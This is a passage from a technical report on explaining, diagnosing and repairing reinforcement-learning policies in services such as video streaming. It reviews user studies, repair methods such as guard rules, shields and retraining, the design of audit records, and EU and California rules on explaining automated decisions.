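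How people work through an explanation also matters. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted the US Army's after-action review, a structured debriefing, to the assessment of AI agents. Sixty-five people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI examined an agent that plays a version of StarCraft II. The agent predicts what will happen after each possible action. A diagram showed participants five of the 20 actions it had considered, the situations it predicted would follow and its estimated chance of winning.

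The diagrams contained ten faults, five in the predicted situations and five in the estimated chances of winning. In one, the agent predicted two new units from a building that can produce only one per round. In another, it estimated a better than 99 percent chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1 percent chance if it bought two. Everyone saw the same diagrams, but the structured-review group also had to write down what had happened at each decision, why, and what they would change, and to finish one row of the diagram before starting another.

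| | Structured review | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision (share of reports that were real faults) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The structured group did better on every fault. The paper describes people in this group as almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their average recall was about three times as high. Because every group worked with the diagrams, the experiment shows the benefit of the review procedure but can't show whether the explanation itself helped.

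Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the faults, and most of what they reported was not a fault. The task was also easier than a real investigation, because the researchers had told participants that the agent would lose and had exaggerated faults that were hard to see. The researchers had originally found these faults with scripts that searched for impossible predictions. A streaming team could use a similar script to check that a world model never predicts the buffer growing by more than one chunk per download. Such scripts take little effort to run and aren't affected by fatigue, but they work only for faults that somebody can describe in advance.

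An unsuspected shortcut is harder to find, and the best-known negative result on this comes from image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to training images so that classifiers would learn to rely on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who did not know what the artefact was. They tried methods that highlight parts of the image, measure the influence of named concepts or list influential training examples. All were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also suggest that a classifier relied on an artefact when it did not.

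Saliency maps failed to show that the Pong agents relied on the wrong paddle, but a decision tree exposed it. People can easily accept a map that highlights plausible things, but a rule for playing Pong that ignores the ball is obviously odd. So a readable rule may be better than a map at exposing a fault nobody suspects, as long as the rule is short and its inputs have names.

### Naming the cause

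Once people know that an agent is misbehaving, they have to work out when and why. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024), in *ASQ-IT*, built a tool that lets them look for the conditions themselves. A user chooses how a video clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between, and the tool retrieves matching clips from recordings of the agent. It translates the menu choices into a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. For example, a request for clips in which condition c holds from the start until the end state is reached becomes

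(start and c) and next (c until end)

A streaming engineer could query for sessions that start with ten seconds of buffered video, stay at the top bitrate and end in a freeze.

To test ASQ-IT, the researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students with some AI training watched two videos of this behavior, learned that the fault was a tendency to crash, and suggested what might trigger it. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT. The other five watched up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, which picks moments where the predicted returns of the best and worst actions differ most.

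| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trigger among first guesses | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score before investigating (out of 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score afterwards | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of the four people who had guessed correctly switched to a vaguer answer. They couldn't call up the clips they needed to test their ideas, whereas ASQ-IT users could look for cases that would disprove theirs. The study is too small to establish a difference in final answers. Even if the tools were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour about three times in ten. ASQ-IT also treats the agent as a black box, so any advantage comes from searching recorded behaviour, which an engineer can do without interpreting the network.

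Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found a large benefit from showing people what an agent had expected. Alongside an ordinary world model, they trained a *reverse world model*, which predicts the earlier state from the later state and the action. They used the same recordings for both, with the order of events reversed for the second. A user who wanted the agent to turn left, for example, could see what the surroundings would have had to look like for it to do so.

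Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in four scenarios. In each scenario, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw, with each snapshot, a picture of what the robot had expected. To identify the change, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 6 percent chance of being right.

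| Change to the surroundings | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

The explanations did not noticeably change how long people took. The improvement in naming a cause is the clearest in any of these studies, but it comes from a favourable case. The agents had trained in a world where nothing moved, and the researchers had deliberately made them unable to cope with change. One of the four snapshots always showed the moment the agent went wrong, so participants did not have to search a long recording for it. The correct answer was also always a difference between the expected scene and the real one, which is what the pictures showed. If a policy fails because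 of a badly chosen reward, its expectations may match reality, and then a picture of them would not help.

### Choosing a repair

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, went further and showed people how a failure could have been avoided. Their method takes the last k actions before a failure and looks for a similar sequence that would have prevented it. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly changes and recombines candidate sequences. A candidate has to prevent the failure when everything outside the agent's control happens exactly as before. The algorithm then prefers candidates that

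- make small changes to the actions,
- change few of them,
- change recent actions rather than early ones, and
- still prevent the failure when outside conditions vary.

It keeps several candidates that represent different compromises, because one user may want the fewest changes and another the most reliable result.

The last criterion helps choose between two corrections to the three-chunk streaming session. If a failure means a freeze of more than a second, changing one action would have prevented it, either by lowering the first chunk to 0.75 Mbps or by lowering the second to 1.85 Mbps. The second correction is more reliable because, if the connection had delivered 1.5 Mbps instead of 2, it would have led to a freeze of only 0.8 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for the first.

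On a simulated highway, ACTER's search used the last five actions and found a way to avoid 89 percent of 247 crashes. The best competing method, which tried random alternatives when the agent was unsure, found a way to avoid 53 percent. On average, ACTER's corrections also worked in 85 percent of simulated traffic variations. On a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found a correction for all 62 failures, but every method scored zero for reliability under other weather.

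These good technical results did not lead to a similar benefit for people. Sixty participants recruited online each studied ten crashes with explanations. Half saw ACTER's alternative actions, and half saw only which action to change. All of them then looked at nine new crashes without explanations and had to say which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead.

| | Alternative actions shown | Only the responsible action shown |
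|---|---|---|
| Found the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.0% | 18.5% |

In the first row, the two groups differ by one answer out of 270 each. People in both groups found the right moment much more often than they found a correction that worked.

The study doesn't show that explanations are useless for diagnosis, because every group received them. It also tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new crashes unaided, whereas an engineer would normally have an explanation of the actual failure and a simulator for trying the suggested correction. But if a service used such explanations to train its support staff, this study would be a reason to doubt that the training worked.

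In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) let people repair an agent's behavior themselves. Thirteen people without expertise in reinforcement learning watched an agent play a copy of Super Mario Bros. If it kept running into an enemy, for example, a participant could pause the game and ask why it hadn't jumped. The system would compare what the agent expected from jumping and from the action it took, and state the agent's immediate goal. The participant then filled in a form with the relevant features of the situation, a better action and a goal, such as killing the enemy.

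The agent practised in a small training environment built from that form, starting each attempt with the suggested action, and stopped once it reached the goal three times. The system then changed the policy in every state that shared the chosen features. This took 5 to 30 seconds. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi conclude that people could diagnose and repair the agent's behaviour and adapt its style of play to their taste. Both the explanation and the quick retraining may have contributed, since someone who can test a correction within half a minute may find a good one by trial and error, even without understanding the cause.

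### Misplaced confidence

Participants who saw ACTER's alternative actions reported greater confidence in their understanding of the agent, but they were no better at diagnosing and correcting failures. Gajcin and Dusparic find this worrying because people might rely on a system that they do not really understand. They note that earlier work on supervised learning also found that counterfactual explanations raised people's confidence without justification.

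The evidence for this effect is weaker than it first appears, because confidence was one of eight ratings compared with one-sided tests, and its p-value of 0.034 would not be significant after the usual correction for eight comparisons. Other studies suggest that the effect depends on whether people can check their ideas. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users changed their confidence in a way their results justified, and four of those six became less confident. Only one user became more confident in a partly wrong answer. In the coffee experiment, explanations raised participants' accuracy and their trust in the agent, but participants had seen the agent fail in every scenario, so the extra trust was not obviously deserved.

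An engineer's feeling of understanding a fault is therefore poor evidence that the diagnosis is right. It is safer to test the diagnosis, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for saliency maps, by predicting what a replay will show before running it.

### From planted faults to a live service

Planting faults makes these experiments possible because the researchers know the right answer, but it also removes much of the difficulty of finding rare failures. Participants knew or could easily guess that something was wrong, and the fault appeared in the material they were given. ASQ-IT's driving fault occurred whenever the car reached a certain position, so the recordings contained plenty of examples. If the fault had occurred in one episode in 100,000, a modest library of clips would probably have contained no examples for a query to retrieve. False alarms would also be a bigger problem. Most reports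 from Khanna's participants were wrong even though each diagram contained several faults, and a reviewer checking mostly sound decisions would have many more chances to be wrong.

Explanations could be more or less useful in services than in games. Anyone can see that a car has crashed in a game, but judging whether a bitrate was reasonable takes some knowledge of streaming. However, a streaming policy's named inputs may be easier to explain than a screen full of moving objects.

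Most participants also knew little about AI, often because the researchers had excluded anyone who did. Engineers understand rewards and training, and they can replay a session, count actions or retrain a policy. They should get more out of a good explanation, but they can also do more without one. A fair test would compare an explanation method with the best ordinary debugging the same people could do in the same time. EvalXRL's control without an explanation method is designed to make this comparison for coding agents, but the human studies mostly compare one explanation with another or with a much more limited view of the agent.

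Some practitioners report that explanations have helped them find and fix faults. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners working in areas including recommender systems, games, wind farms and self-driving cars. One said explanations had shown that a car kept colliding at roundabouts because it treated them as intersections and looked for traffic lights. The team then built a separate module for roundabouts. Another saw from a saliency map that a StarCraft agent was focusing on the background, suspected a misleading reward and changed the algorithm, which then worked.

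Wu and colleagues also built a system that removes objects from an agent's observations, checks how its decision changes and describes the result in ordinary language. Seven developers found 20.9 percent more abnormal behaviours and limitations with it than with the baseline method. This experiment is closer to a service engineer's situation than most of the others, but seven people are too few for a precise estimate. The two stories about repairs are encouraging, but nobody knows whether the same engineers would have found the causes by watching recordings. Interviewees also had complaints, and one said that the decision tree imitating their agent explained only obvious actions and gave clearly wrong explanations of sophisticated ones.

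Another reply is that researchers have tested the methods badly. People may need several explanations at once, as in Anderson's experiment, or a procedure for using them, as in Khanna's. They may also need to ask follow-up questions. These points are reasonable, so a poor result from one study doesn't show that a method fails everywhere. But they also make the methods harder to judge, because a defender can blame almost any failure on how the researchers presented the explanation. EvalXRL has a similar problem because its scores will depend partly on how well someone has written the instructions and examples for each method. Rachum and colleagues plan to publish these materials and let the inventors of each method supply their own.

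They also accept that explanations can be valuable even when they don't help anyone fix a fault. An explanation might help a regulator hold a company to account or a customer understand a decision. Those uses need their own tests. For an engineer diagnosing a failed session, the relevant evidence is whether explanations lead to more successful repairs.

A company could collect that evidence itself by planting faults in some copies of its own policy, leaving other copies sound, and giving an explanation tool to a randomly chosen half of its engineers. The main obstacle is the number of attempts required. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the coffee experiment, the company would need about 23 independent attempts per group, but it would need nearly 390 per group to detect a rise in correct diagnoses from 42 to 52 percent. Few companies have enough engineers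 for that, so it makes sense to run such tests with coding agents first and then check the most promising methods with people.

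## Repairing the policy and keeping an audit record

An engineer who has found the cause of a failure, and confirmed it by replay, still has to choose a repair. The right one depends on the cause:

| Cause found | Repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The policy chooses badly in a known range of states, for unknown reasons | A guard rule that overrides it there, or a simpler fallback policy | The rule also fires in harmless sessions |
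| Training contained too few similar situations | More training on those conditions | The policy gets worse in common conditions |
| The policy makes bad choices at a few critical steps | Retraining that starts from those steps | The policy forgets how to handle ordinary starts |
| The reward favours the wrong behaviour | A changed reward | Decisions change in every session |
| The state lacks the necessary information | A new input, or a person who takes over | People are slow and expensive |
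| A sensor, player or threshold is at fault | Correcting that component | Retraining the policy would leave the fault in place |

### Guard rules and fallbacks

A guard rule is usually the fastest repair because it doesn't change the policy network. The toy streaming policy picked the top bitrate when throughput was 6 Mbps and the buffer held only 2 seconds of video. A guard could reject any chunk predicted to take longer to download than the buffered video will last. A chunk at the top bitrate would take 2.9 seconds, so the guard would switch to 2.85 Mbps, which would take 1.9 seconds.

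The guard can also lower video quality unnecessarily. Suppose it fires by mistake at one decision in 1,000, because the speed estimate briefly dips, and each mistake lowers one chunk from 2.85 to 1.85 Mbps. About 5 percent of 48-chunk sessions would contain at least one mistake. Each mistake reduces Pensieve's reward by 3 points, one for the lower bitrate and two for the changes down and back up, which averages 0.14 points over all sessions. Preventing a one-minute freeze in one session out of 100,000 gains only 0.0026 points. The loss is more than 50 times the gain, so keeping the fault gives a higher average reward. The operators may still prefer a slightly blurred chunk for one viewer in 20 to a frozen picture for a few, but they have to make that decision themselves.

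Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, built a guard from the same material as an explanation. For a finished policy, they train two extra critics. One predicts the reward for the task, and the other, Q_risk, predicts future safety violations. A graph then summarises the policy's behaviour, with groups of similar states as nodes, actions as arrows and both predictions attached. Developers use the graph to find risky states and force harmful actions there to see how much damage they do. The patch is a *shield*, which hands the decision to a separate safety policy whenever

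Q_risk(state, chosen action) > threshold

The main experiment used a simulated task in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers measured safety as the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acted safely. Forcing harmful actions in half of the risky states reduced this share by about 72 percent. With the best of three safety methods added, the same attack had little effect.

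This is good evidence for the shield but weaker evidence for the explanation, because the shield uses the risk estimate directly and would work even if nobody looked at the graph. The graph correctly predicted 63 percent of the original agent's actions but only 32 to 34 percent of the patched agents' actions. In a study with 270 participants, 70 to 90 percent of those who saw the full explanation identified the safer of two agents, depending on the patch, compared with 80 to 90 percent of those who saw a graph without the risk estimates. All participants had also watched videos of the agents succeeding and failing.

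The experiment also forced the harmful actions on the agent, so it does not show how well a shield catches a policy's own rare mistakes. If the risk critic's training data did not include a particular failure, its estimate will probably stay below the threshold, so the shield will not activate.

### More training on rare conditions

Meng and colleagues repaired their copy of Pensieve by repeating the records that contained the bitrates it was missing. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to training the network itself, starting with recordings of real connections from Puffer, the live-television site. Fewer than 6.5 percent of the recordings had an average speed below 0.98 Mbps, the average bitrate of the highest quality. Picking recordings at random would therefore train the policy mostly on connections where almost any choice works.

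Plume corrects this in three stages:

1. It computes many statistical features of each recording and keeps those that best separate the recordings into groups.
2. It clusters the recordings by these features.
3. It picks recordings for training with a weight for each cluster. The static version uses 1 divided by the cluster's share of the data. The dynamic version keeps adjusting the weights towards clusters where the policy seems to have the most room to improve.

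If 5 percent of recordings are in a slow cluster and 95 percent in a fast one, static weighting draws half of the training sessions from each cluster, so each slow recording appears 19 times as often as each fast one.

Plume chooses whole sessions, which matters because repeating old steps gives the policy no new practice on slow connections. In an early experiment, Patel and colleagues tried *prioritised experience replay*, a standard technique that repeats individual logged steps where the network's predictions were worst. It made no significant difference, while picking slow and fast connections in equal numbers improved results on slow connections and on the full set of recordings.

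They then tested Gelato, their streaming policy, on Puffer from October 2022 to October 2023. The version trained with Plume is *maguro*, the policy that CrystalBox later explained. As *Learning in situ* describes, Puffer assigns each session to an algorithm at random and does not tell viewers which one they have, so differences between the groups are most likely due to the algorithms. The compared algorithms streamed a total of 58.9 years of video. The next table compares two versions of Gelato with the BOLA1 settings that Alomar and colleagues had chosen using CausalSim.

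| Version of Gelato | Stalling | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on random recordings | 45% less | +0.27 dB |
| Trained with Plume | 75% less | +0.28 dB |

The headline figure of 75 percent therefore combines the effects of a new policy design and rebalanced training. The two rows show that rebalancing cut the remaining stalling by about 55 percent and left average quality almost unchanged. The researchers put the best of four training runs of each version on the site, so a single run might do worse. Quality also varied more from chunk to chunk with Plume's version (0.77 dB) than with the CausalSim settings (0.67 dB).

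This is the strongest live evidence for any repair described here. Patel and colleagues diagnosed the training data rather than explaining the policy's decisions. Their method suits conditions that are uncommon but present in the data. They trained on 40,000 recordings, which would have only a 33 percent chance of containing a one-in-100,000 condition. Repeating a single example thousands of times would mostly teach the policy to memorise it. For faults that rare, an engineer first needs a failure search to produce more examples.

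### Retraining from critical steps

An engineer who knows where sessions go wrong can restart the simulator at those steps and let the policy practise. Cheng and colleagues used StateMask in this way, but *RICE* found that training only from critical steps can make a policy worse. Its own procedure mixes the starting points:

1. With probability p, run the policy, use a mask network to find the most important step in that episode, and start the next training episode there.
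2. Otherwise, start from an ordinary beginning.
3. Add a bonus to the reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the policy tries something new.

The bonus comes from a network that learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The first network predicts poorly in states that were rare in its training, so its error measures how unfamiliar a state is.

The experiments covered eight tasks. Four of them are shown here, with average reward after retraining. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

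| Task | Before | Ordinary further training | Critical steps only | RICE with random steps | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
| Hopping robot | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |

The last two columns use the same retraining method and differ only in how the steps to retrain from were chosen, so the gap between them shows what the explanation contributed. On driving, the gap was 5.3 points, about three times the variation between runs. In network defence, retraining from the explained steps improved the agent, while retraining from random steps made it worse. For the hopping robot, the gap was smaller than the variation between runs. Few other experiments show so clearly how much an interpretability method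 contributes to a repair.

Starting between a quarter and half of the episodes from a critical step (p between 0.25 and 0.5) worked best, while starting all or none of them there did poorly. For a rare failure, the practical gain could be large. A million ordinary training sessions would contain about ten examples of a one-in-100,000 fault. If a quarter of those sessions started from saved critical steps of known failures, the policy would get 250,000 attempts at them.

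However, the experiments measured average reward, not rare failures. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any step. An important step is not necessarily a mistake, so an engineer repairing a known failure should choose steps where replay has found a better action.

### Changing the reward or calling a person

Changing the reward is the right repair when failed episodes earn high scores, as with the kangaroo that stayed at the bottom punching monkeys. But it also affects sessions that had no fault. Choosing 4.30 Mbps over 1.85 adds 2.45 points to a chunk's reward, ignoring the penalty for switching. With Pensieve's weight of 4.3 on freezing, the higher bitrate is worth choosing unless the chance of a one-second freeze exceeds 57 percent. Raising the weight to 80 lowers that threshold to 3 percent. Because so many ordinary decisions change, the engineer has to test the policy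 again from the beginning. Brown and Young's experiments also suggest that some of the old behaviour may survive the retraining.

Handing a case to a person works only for decisions that can wait, such as refunds. On Taobao, staff repaired technical failures but not chats in which the customer was already frustrated, so the handover has to come early. It also has to be selective. If a support service handles a million conversations a day and a trigger sends 0.1 percent of them to staff, reviewing those 1,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, they would find at most ten real cases a day.

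### When a repair moves the failure

A repair can fix the failure under investigation and cause another one. *Kintsugi* (2026) describes a system that controls robots with readable rules and repairs the rules after failures. On a nut-assembly task, some candidate repairs slowed down runs that had already succeeded, and others "solved one seed while breaking another", where a seed sets the random details of a run. The system rejected these candidates because it accepts a repair only if the target improves and a protected set of earlier cases does not get worse.

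Retraining on failures creates the same problem more gradually. *Learning from Failures* (2026) warns that adding all failed attempts to a model's training can degrade it. Its method keeps testing the model on problems it has previously solved. If performance drops, the method raises the share of successful examples in training, and it penalises lost abilities more heavily than it rewards new ones.

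A check can easily miss this. Suppose a service has 10 million sessions a day, 10,000 of them from one model of television, and 5 percent of the sessions on that model fail. After a repair, an engineer runs 300 new sessions on it and none fails. If the true failure rate were still 5 percent, the chance of this would be about one in 5 million, so the repair has almost certainly helped. By the 3/n bound, the rate is now probably below 1 percent.

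The result gives no information about any other television. Suppose the repair raised the failure rate everywhere else from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000:

| | Failures a day before | Failures a day after |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired model | 500 | 0 to 100 |
| All other devices | 100 | 999 |
| Total | 600 | 999 to 1,099 |

The service would be worse off, and 300 test sessions on other devices would have only a 3 percent chance of including a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 sessions without a failure.

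A simulator test is more informative if the engineer replays the same sessions with the old and new policies, using the same random numbers, and lists the sessions whose outcomes differ. If only 40 of 30,000 sessions change, a person can review all 40, including any that moved closer to failure without crossing the severity threshold.

The final repair must also be tested on 300 sessions that were not used to choose it. A repair that still fails 1 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of passing a 300-session test. If an engineer tests 20 such repairs on 300 sessions each, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one passes.

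Each repaired failure should become a permanent test. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) writes this as

S_{t+1} = S_t ∪ F_t

where S_t is the set of regression tests before a round of repairs and F_t is the set of newly found failures. Some of these cases should stay out of the training data, because a policy that has practised on a test can pass it without having learned anything general. Policies that choose at random also need several runs of each case.

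After the simulator tests, the service can give the new policy to a random 1 percent of sessions. At 10 million sessions a day, that yields 300,000 sessions in three days. This is enough to notice a new failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 sessions, if somebody counts failures as well as tracking averages.

### What the audit record has to contain

An outside auditor should be able to reconstruct a failure without relying on the company's account. Many companies already log actions and rewards, but these are not enough to show why an action was likely. *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance* (Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues, 2023) describes ARLIN, a toolkit that records the observation, action and reward at every step, along with the policy's internal data, such as its confidence and predicted return.

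The internal data help to separate kinds of failure. In a game about landing a spacecraft, ARLIN grouped similar steps and compared predicted returns with actual rewards. In one group, the lander hit the ground hard when the predicted return was already low, so the failure may have begun with a mistake much earlier. In another, it drifted off the screen despite a high predicted return, which suggests that training had taught the policy to misjudge the situation.

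A useful record also contains the random number behind each choice, the action that the system really carried out, and the later stages of the investigation. Here is an invented entry for the three-chunk streaming session from the first section, on a service that counts a freeze of more than one second as a failure:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Release 41, with a digital fingerprint of the weights, code and guard settings |
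| State received at chunk 2 | Recent speeds 2.0 Mbps; buffer 6.3 s; last bitrate 1.85 Mbps; next chunk 1.2 to 17.2 megabits; 2 chunks left |
| Action probabilities | 4.30 Mbps: 0.90; 1.85 Mbps: 0.08; all others: 0.02 |
| Random number and choice | Seed 7713, draw 0.41, which selects 4.30 Mbps |
| Action carried out | The player requested the 4.30 Mbps file |
| Outcome | Freeze of 2.3 s; session score −6.79 |
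| Critical step | Chunk 2; replay at 1.85 Mbps gives no freeze and a score of 5.55 |
| Explanation | A buffer reading above 6 s triggers the jump even on a slow connection |
| Test of the explanation | In 20 similar sessions, starting with 2 s less video cut the number of jumps from 18 to 1; changing the number of chunks left altered none |
| Repair | Guard rejects chunks that would take longer to download than the buffer lasts |
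| Result of the repair | Guard picks 2.85 Mbps; no freeze; score 4.55 |
| Regression case | Network trace and seed saved as case 212; passes if no freeze exceeds 1 s |
| Wider check | No failures in 300 new sessions of the same kind; no new failures in 30,000 others |

The auditor can ask the company to run release 41 on the recorded state. If it does not give the top bitrate a probability of 0.90, either the version or the state in the record is wrong. The random number can then be used to confirm that these probabilities led to that choice. The company can run both checks in front of the auditor without handing over the weights.

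To test an explanation, the engineer changes one input that should matter and one that should not. This check is common, according to the survey by Cheng and colleagues. The audit entry needs both results, because an explanation that listed every input as important would pass the first test. It should also include explanations that failed, so the auditor knows how many the engineer tried.

An audit record for a small policy needs little storage. Pensieve's 25 inputs and six probabilities take about 124 bytes per decision, or 6 kilobytes per session, which comes to 60 gigabytes a day for 10 million sessions. A service agent's record is larger because its state is the entire conversation, including the company's rules and every tool result. A company that cannot keep everything should keep all the failures and a random sample of the rest, since an auditor who sees only failures cannot tell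 what was unusual about them. Data-protection law also limits how long a company may keep records about identifiable people.

### What the law requires a service to explain

Most of the deep RL services in this report have no legal duty to explain an individual decision. The main European and Californian rules apply only to certain effects, sectors or kinds of company:

| Rule | Where it applies | Services usually outside it |
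|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, with legal or similarly significant effects | Bitrates, notifications, most recommendations |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects based on certain high-risk systems, for example in credit or employment | Bitrates, notifications, shopping recommendations, ordinary retail prices |
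| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Recommender systems on online platforms, except those of small companies | Bitrates, ride dispatch, support agents |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Decisions made without human involvement about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare | Bitrates, notifications, recommendations, ordinary retail prices |

A language-model agent that refuses a small refund would probably fall outside all four. An agent that closes a customer's account without human review might come under the GDPR, depending on how much the account matters to that person.

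The leading case on the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told the customer that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it provided suggested a very good credit standing, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

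The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

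The words "actually applied" make surrogates risky, although the ruling does not mention them. If a decision tree agrees with the network in 98 percent of cases and this customer is in the other 2 percent, the tree describes a procedure that did not produce the decision. Checking that the two agree for this customer helps, but they could still agree for different reasons. It is safer to change the customer's data, rerun the deployed policy and report which changes would have altered the result. When a company has put the surrogate into service, as Facebook did with its linear rule, the surrogate is the procedure, and the company only has to explain it clearly. In either case, the company needs to record the policy version and the state so that it can show later what it applied.

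Article 86 of the AI Act, as published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a person makes the final decision using the system's output. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The list includes systems that assign work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so some ride-dispatch policies could qualify. A surrogate might help identify the main elements if it is accurate for the decision in question.

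Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. The new date for those in Annex III is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from the postponed duties, but it depends on a system counting as high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before then. The European Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR were still under negotiation when the amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

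The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms which criteria matter most to their recommendations and why. This is a general description rather than an explanation of one decision, so a surrogate with high fidelity on ordinary traffic could help with it, even if it misses rare failures. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large, such as YouTube, must also offer a recommendation option that does not use profiling, pay for an independent audit every year, and explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms when regulators ask. A surrogate alone would not meet that last duty, because regulators can ask about the system itself.

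Businesses in California that already use automated systems for the listed decisions must comply with the state privacy regulator's rules by 1 January 2027. People will be able to ask how the system processed their information and how the business used the result. The rules could cover a ride-hailing policy that sets drivers' pay without human involvement, but would not cover one that only sets passengers' fares. As in Europe, a surrogate would be adequate only if it were correct for the person who asked.
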